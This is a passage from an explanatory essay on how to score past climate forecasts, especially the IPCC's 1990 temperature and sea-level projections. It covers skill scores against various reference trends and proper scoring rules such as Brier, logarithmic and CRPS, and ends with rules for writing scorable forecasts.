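A forecast can easily get a positive score when it is compared with a forecast of no change. If the world warms by 0.24°C per decade, any forecast between 0 and 0.48°C per decade gets a positive score. Some forecasters square the errors before dividing, which turns a score of 0.5 into 0.75, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

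A skill score measures one forecast against another, and Wheatcroft's *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes it as an expression of relative skill. It also differs from a test of consistency. In a 2006 post on julesandjames, the blog of climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves, Annan distinguished whether a forecast was valid from how skilful it was. A forecast with a very wide range can be valid and have no skill.

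Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, applied a score of this kind to the 1988 projection by Hansen's group and found that the projection had skill. It projected too much warming but was still much closer to the measurements than a forecast of no change.

### What the published scores mean

Hausfather and colleagues followed Hargreaves's method and gave the 1990 report a score of 0.63 (range 0.29 to 0.87) for temperature over time and 0.86 (range 0.68 to 0.99) for implied TCR, the warming per unit of forcing.

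A score of 0.63 against a forecast of no change means the error was 37% of the measured warming, and the score's range corresponds to errors of 13 to 71%. For implied TCR, the error was 14%, with a range of 1 to 32%. The projected warming was too high and the projected response to forcing slightly too low, but the scores don't show this because they measure only the size of an error.

Across all the projections in the study, the average score was 0.69 for both temperature and implied TCR. The 1990 report scored slightly below average on temperature and close to the best score of 0.87 on implied TCR. Allowing for the actual forcing did not raise the average. It helped projections that had misjudged the forcing, but it lowered the score of J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection from 0.91 to 0.41 because his errors had cancelled each other out.

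A no-change forecast is a particularly weak benchmark for implied TCR because it assumes that greenhouse gases have no effect on temperature. A forecaster in 1990 could more reasonably have used a climate sensitivity of 3°C, the middle of the accepted range, instead of the IPCC's 2.5°C. That would have raised the projected response by about 12% and removed most of the error.

The temperature score has improved since the study. In NASA's current data, the best-estimate curve scores 0.76 to 2017 and 0.88 to 2025.

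### Changing the reference

The next table replaces the no-change forecast with trends that a forecaster could have extended from 1990. Each trend is a straight line fitted to NASA's current yearly values, and the scores use unrounded figures.

| Reference forecast | Trend (°C per decade) | Score of the model curve to 2017 | Score of the model curve to 2025 | Score of the headline 0.3°C to 2025 |
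|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Trend of 1890–1990 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Trend of 1940–1990 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Trend of 1960–1990 | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Trend of 1970–1990 | 0.20 | about −4 | about 0.2 | about −0.7 |

The IPCC's curve scores much better than the three slowest reference forecasts. The 1970–1990 trend is the only reference that scores better than the curve, and it does so only up to 2017. In 2025, that trend still scores better than the headline rate of 0.3°C per decade.

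The scores in the last row are unstable because the formula divides by the reference's error, which was very small. If the 1970–1990 trend had been 0.19 instead of 0.20°C per decade, the curve's score to 2017 would be about −1.5 instead of −4. Comparing the errors directly is safer. To 2025, the curve was about 0.03°C per decade too high and the continued trend about 0.04 too low. Both errors are within the measured trend's margin of ±0.05, so neither forecast was clearly better.

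The simple forecast does better than the IPCC's when they are scored on temperatures instead of trends. If both start in 1990 from the line fitted to 1970–1990, the continued line is about 0.06°C too low for the average of 2021–2025, and the IPCC's curve is about 0.15°C too high. Scoring on trends gives a different result because the cold years after the Pinatubo eruption made the measured trend since 1990 steeper, and so closer to the IPCC's.

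For sea level, the obvious reference forecast is a continuation of the 1 to 2 cm per decade that the IPCC estimated for the previous century. The measured rise for 1993–2025 was 3.4 cm per decade, so a reference of 1.5 cm has an error of 1.9 cm. The best-estimate curve, at 4.5 cm, has an error of 1.1 cm and scores about 0.4. The headline rate of 6 cm has an error of 2.6 cm and scores about −0.4, so using it for these decades would have been less accurate than assuming that the sea would keep rising at its old rate.

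### Which reference was reasonable in 1990?

Annan explained in julesandjames (2010) why Hargreaves's test compared the 1988 projection with a forecast of no change. They had checked which simple method would have made the best twenty-year forecasts over the whole historical record, trying trends fitted to periods of up to about thirty years. On average, assuming no change beat extending a trend. Earlier trends, such as those of 1880–1910 and 1910–1940, had ended abruptly, and Annan saw no reason why anyone in 1988 should have expected anything different "unless you accept the model's prediction".

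Starting the trend in 1970 relies partly on hindsight, because it is now clear that the present warming began around then. A forecaster in 1990 who used the trend over the conventional thirty years would have predicted warming of 0.14°C per decade, which was less accurate than the IPCC's curve.

The best argument for using the faster trend is that greenhouse gases were increasing, which physical theory predicted would warm the planet, and the warming since 1970 fitted that theory. But a forecaster who extends the trend for that reason is already relying on much of the science that the IPCC used. Comparing the IPCC's projection with this trend therefore tests only whether the IPCC's detailed calculation improved on the assumption that greenhouse warming had begun and would continue at its recent pace. For global temperature up to 2025, the calculation was only slightly better than that assumption.

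Unlike a straight-line extrapolation, the calculation estimated how warming would differ between Business-as-Usual and Scenario D, and it projected an acceleration in sea-level rise that tide gauges had not yet recorded.

### The case for no change

Some forecasting researchers have argued that climate models fail to beat even a forecast of no change. Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) tested such a forecast in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*, using each year's global temperature from 1850 onwards as the prediction for every later year, up to a hundred years ahead. The average error was 0.18°C at twenty years and 0.24°C at fifty. They thought these errors were so small that a better method would be of little use.

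They then tested the IPCC's rate of 0.03°C per year, taken from the 1992 supplement, which had kept the 1990 figure. They divided the sum of the IPCC forecast's errors by the sum of the errors from a no-change forecast, so a value below 1 means the IPCC forecast had the smaller total error. For a forecast starting in 1991 and ending in 2008, they got 0.98, practically a tie. When they used every year from 1991 to 2007 as a starting point, they got 0.84.

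In a third test, they applied the same rate to 1851–1975, and its errors were 7.67 times as large as those of a forecast of no change. This is not a fair test of the IPCC's projection, which assumed that emissions would grow rapidly. By the IPCC's figures, greenhouse forcing grew by about 0.2 watts per square metre per decade between 1900 and 1990, a third of the Business-as-Usual rate, and more slowly before 1900. When forcing grows by 0.2 watts per square metre per decade, the shortcut version of the IPCC's model gives warming of about 0.08°C per decade, compared with the 0.3°C per decade used in the test.

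The test from 1991 is legitimate, but 17 years is short, and 1991 was a warm year just before the Pinatubo eruption affected temperatures. In NASA's current record, the same calculation gives 1.4 for the period to 2008, which is worse for the IPCC than the published result, and 0.8 for the period to 2025. Starting from the 1987–1991 average instead of 1991 alone lowers the 2025 figure to about 0.6. The IPCC's headline rate now beats a forecast of no change, but by less than a comparison of trends suggests, because the temperatures it projected were too high for most of the period.

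Green and colleagues also forecast that every remaining year of the century would be within 0.5°C of 2008. That forecast has already failed, because the Climatic Research Unit's *HadCRUT5 Analysis*, based on the successor to the record they used, puts 2025 at 1.05°C above the 1961–1990 average, nearly 0.6°C warmer than 2008. 2025 was the third-warmest year, so the forecast missed by more in two other years.

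RealClimate had objected to an earlier version of Green and Armstrong's argument on the grounds that IPCC projections had already proved better than a no-change forecast. Hargreaves's result supports that objection for the 1988 projection. Green and Soon still maintained in *Evidence-based Forecasting for Climate Change* that predictions of dangerous warming do not meet the standards of evidence-based forecasting.

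### Climate models against statistical methods

Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, made a more careful comparison. They tested several statistical methods on global temperature, including a no-change forecast, neural networks and Holt's method, which repeatedly updates its estimates of the current level and trend. For ten-year forecasts, they also included DePreSys, a Met Office climate model that starts from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere.

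The table gives average errors in °C. The years are those being forecast, so the twenty-year forecasts for 2002–2007 date from 1982–1987.

| Method | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1958–2007 | 20 years ahead, 2002–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.386 |
| Holt's method | 0.088 | 0.355 | 0.195 |
| Neural network with carbon dioxide emissions | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.125 |
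| DePreSys | 0.127 | – | – |

Over the fifty years from 1958, extending the trend was much less accurate than assuming no change, though it was twice as accurate for the last six years. It became the more accurate method for forecasts made in the 1980s, but nobody could have known this in 1990 because the outcomes were still more than a decade away.

DePreSys beat the no-change forecast but not the better statistical methods. Combining Holt's forecasts with those of DePreSys reduced the standard error by 18%, which Fildes and Kourentzes took as evidence that the climate model had not captured the recent trend properly. But they did not side with Green and colleagues. They wrote that their results gave no support to people who reject global warming altogether, and that the success of the network that used emissions supported a causal role for emissions.

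Keenlyside (2011), in *Commentary on "Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change"*, welcomed the attempt to test the models' forecasting accuracy but doubted the results. The ranking of methods changed greatly with the period and the forecast horizon, as expected with so few independent events. Keenlyside also questioned whether tests over a decade are much help in judging projections over a century, because natural variations matter more over the shorter period and external forcing matters more over the longer one.

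The forecasts that Fildes and Kourentzes published for later years support the first objection. A neural network using only past temperatures had the smallest ten-year errors for 1968–2007, but it then produced the worst forecast, a cooling of about 0.35°C from 2007 to 2027. Holt's method, which had one of the worst long-term records, forecast warming of 0.30°C from 2007 to 2017, and NASA's record shows 0.26°C.

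Other work has found that simple methods are hard to beat over a decade. *An Evaluation of Decadal Probability Forecasts from State-of-the-Art Climate Models* (Suckling and Smith, 2013) compared climate models with a simple empirical model and found that the empirical model often did better. Hargreaves and Annan (2014) considered the models' projections of long-term global warming and its broad pattern credible, but found little evidence of trustworthy predictions for small areas or for periods of a year to a decade.

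### A forecast that came with a range

Myles Allen and colleagues published a forecast in 2000 that is easier to score than the IPCC's. They adjusted how a Met Office climate model, HadCM2, responded to greenhouse gases and aerosols so that it fit temperatures from 1946 to 1996. This gave both a central forecast and a range of uncertainty. According to the Oxford Martin School, they forecast that the decade ending in December 2012 would be 0.25°C warmer than the decade ending in August 1996.

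*Test of a decadal climate forecast* (Allen, Mitchell and Stott, 2013) checked the result. According to Carbon Brief's *What does it mean when a climate model gets it right?* (2013), the forecast was correct to within a few hundredths of a degree, and every individual year also fell within the range. In NASA's current record, the two decades differ by about 0.30°C, so the match is now slightly less exact. Continuing the 1970–1990 trend would have given 0.33°C, which is at least as close.

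The test also compared the probabilities that different forecasts had assigned to the observed outcome. The 2000 forecast had assigned the highest probability, and the newer generation of climate models came second. Both did better than a random walk, in which temperature varies randomly without any forced trend.

Annan liked the exercise but criticised parts of it in julesandjames' *Decadal prediction stuff part 2* (2013). Annan argued that the original range was so wide that only a very large jump in temperature would have fallen outside it, and that the precise match of the central forecast was lucky. Annan also doubted that one outcome could show which method was better, since the outcome fell within the newer models' range too. The forecast used data only up to 1996, but the forecasters had seen several more years of warming at about the predicted rate before they published. Annan suggested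 that they might not have submitted the work if temperatures had been departing from the forecast.

These criticisms make the result less convincing, but they were possible only because the forecast, unlike the IPCC's 1990 forecast, gave a probability for its range.

### Scoring rules for probabilities

Statisticians score probability forecasts with several proper scoring rules. Like the interval score, these rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. Lower scores are better in the versions used here.

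The **Brier score** applies to events that either happen or don't. It is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

The **logarithmic score** is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then occurs gets an infinitely bad score. For a quantity such as temperature, the probability density at the outcome replaces p. Annan's reading of the chart in the test by Allen and colleagues implies that this density was about three times as high for the newer climate models as for the random walk, an advantage of ln 3, or about 1.1.

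The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) uses the whole forecast distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x − o))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most x, and H is 0 below the outcome o and 1 above it. The score is low if most of the probability is close to the outcome. For a forecast of a single number, the score equals the absolute error, so a distribution and a best estimate can be scored on the same scale.

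None of these rules can score the 1990 report as published. The scorer first has to choose a probability for the range and a shape for the distribution, and decide whether to adjust for the actual forcing. The next table shows how much the choice of probability matters. It treats the model curve's range for 1990–2025 (0.17 to 0.36°C per decade) as the middle 66% or the middle 90% of a bell curve, without adjusting for forcing.

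| Score to 2025 | Range treated as 66% | Range treated as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Implied probability of more than 0.2°C per decade | 74% | 87% |
| Brier score for that event | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic score for that event | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| CRPS for the trend (°C per decade) | 0.027 | 0.019 |

The Brier score for the same published IPCC numbers is about four times better under the 90% reading than under the 66% reading. The 90% reading scores better because it is more confident and the outcome was close to the best estimate. It would have scored worse than the 66% reading if the outcome had been far from the best estimate.

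### One trend is about one case

NASA's record since 1990 contains 36 yearly temperatures, but they aren't 36 independent tests of the projection. They all test a single projected trend, and if that trend is too steep, the forecast will be too warm in most later years. Natural fluctuations also last from one year to the next. If the deviations from the trend in neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.5, for example, n years give about as much information about an average as n × (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) independent years, so 36 years count as about 12.

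Overlapping forecasts exaggerate the amount of evidence in the same way, but on a larger scale. Green and colleagues calculated 10,750 errors from fewer than 160 yearly temperatures, a record that contains only seven separate twenty-year periods. The last column of Fildes and Kourentzes's results is based on six forecasts for six consecutive years, which amount to hardly more than one independent case.

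One accurate forecast is weak evidence of a good method. If people guessed the warming rate at random between 0 and 0.5°C per decade, about one in eight would get as close to the measured trend to 2025 as the IPCC's curve did. The IPCC's physical reasoning is a much better reason to trust its method than the small error in this one forecast.

The choice of which forecasts to score makes the problem worse. People remember the old forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong, and they usually know the outcomes when they choose which to re-examine, so defenders of climate science can pick successes and critics can pick failures. Hausfather and colleagues reduced this risk by using fixed selection criteria, but they could still find only published projections, and several came from the same few research groups.

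### How to write a forecast that can be scored

Fildes and Kourentzes argue that any meaningful evaluation has to specify the variable, the time horizon and the information available to the forecaster. The difficulties with the 1990 report suggest some more detailed rules:

- **Define the quantity exactly.** Name the dataset, the years to average and the baseline. "About 1°C above the present value by 2025" leaves open whether the present means the hot year 1990 or the late 1980s.
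- **Give values for intermediate dates.** A table at five-year intervals would have prevented many of the arguments about 0.3°C per decade.
- **Publish the conditions as numbers.** The 1990 report did this well for forcing, which is why later researchers could separate errors in forcing from errors in the climate's response. A forecast should also explain how to adjust the result if the conditions turn out differently.
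- **Attach probabilities to ranges.** Several points on the distribution, such as the 5th, 17th, 50th, 83rd and 95th percentiles, are better than a single range. Forecasters should also list the uncertainties they have left out.
- **Choose the reference and the scoring rule in advance.** Otherwise a critic can pick the trend of 1970–1990 and a defender can pick no change, and both will be right.
- **Keep the code and the output.** Annan and others tried to rerun the model behind the 1988 projection, but the code had changed and gave substantially different results. That left them with one printed graph of global temperature.
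- **Make many forecasts and score all of them.** Separate forecasts for regions, ocean heat, glaciers and ice sheets provide more evidence than global temperature alone, even if they are not fully independent. A date for the scoring, fixed at the start, stops anyone from waiting for a favourable year.

A forecast that follows these rules, made with the 1990 report's model, might have read: "If forcing grows by 2.1 watts per square metre between 1990 and 2025, there is an 80% chance that 2021–2025 will be 0.6 to 1.2°C warmer on average than 1986–1990. If forcing grows by 10% less, both ends of that range fall by 10%."
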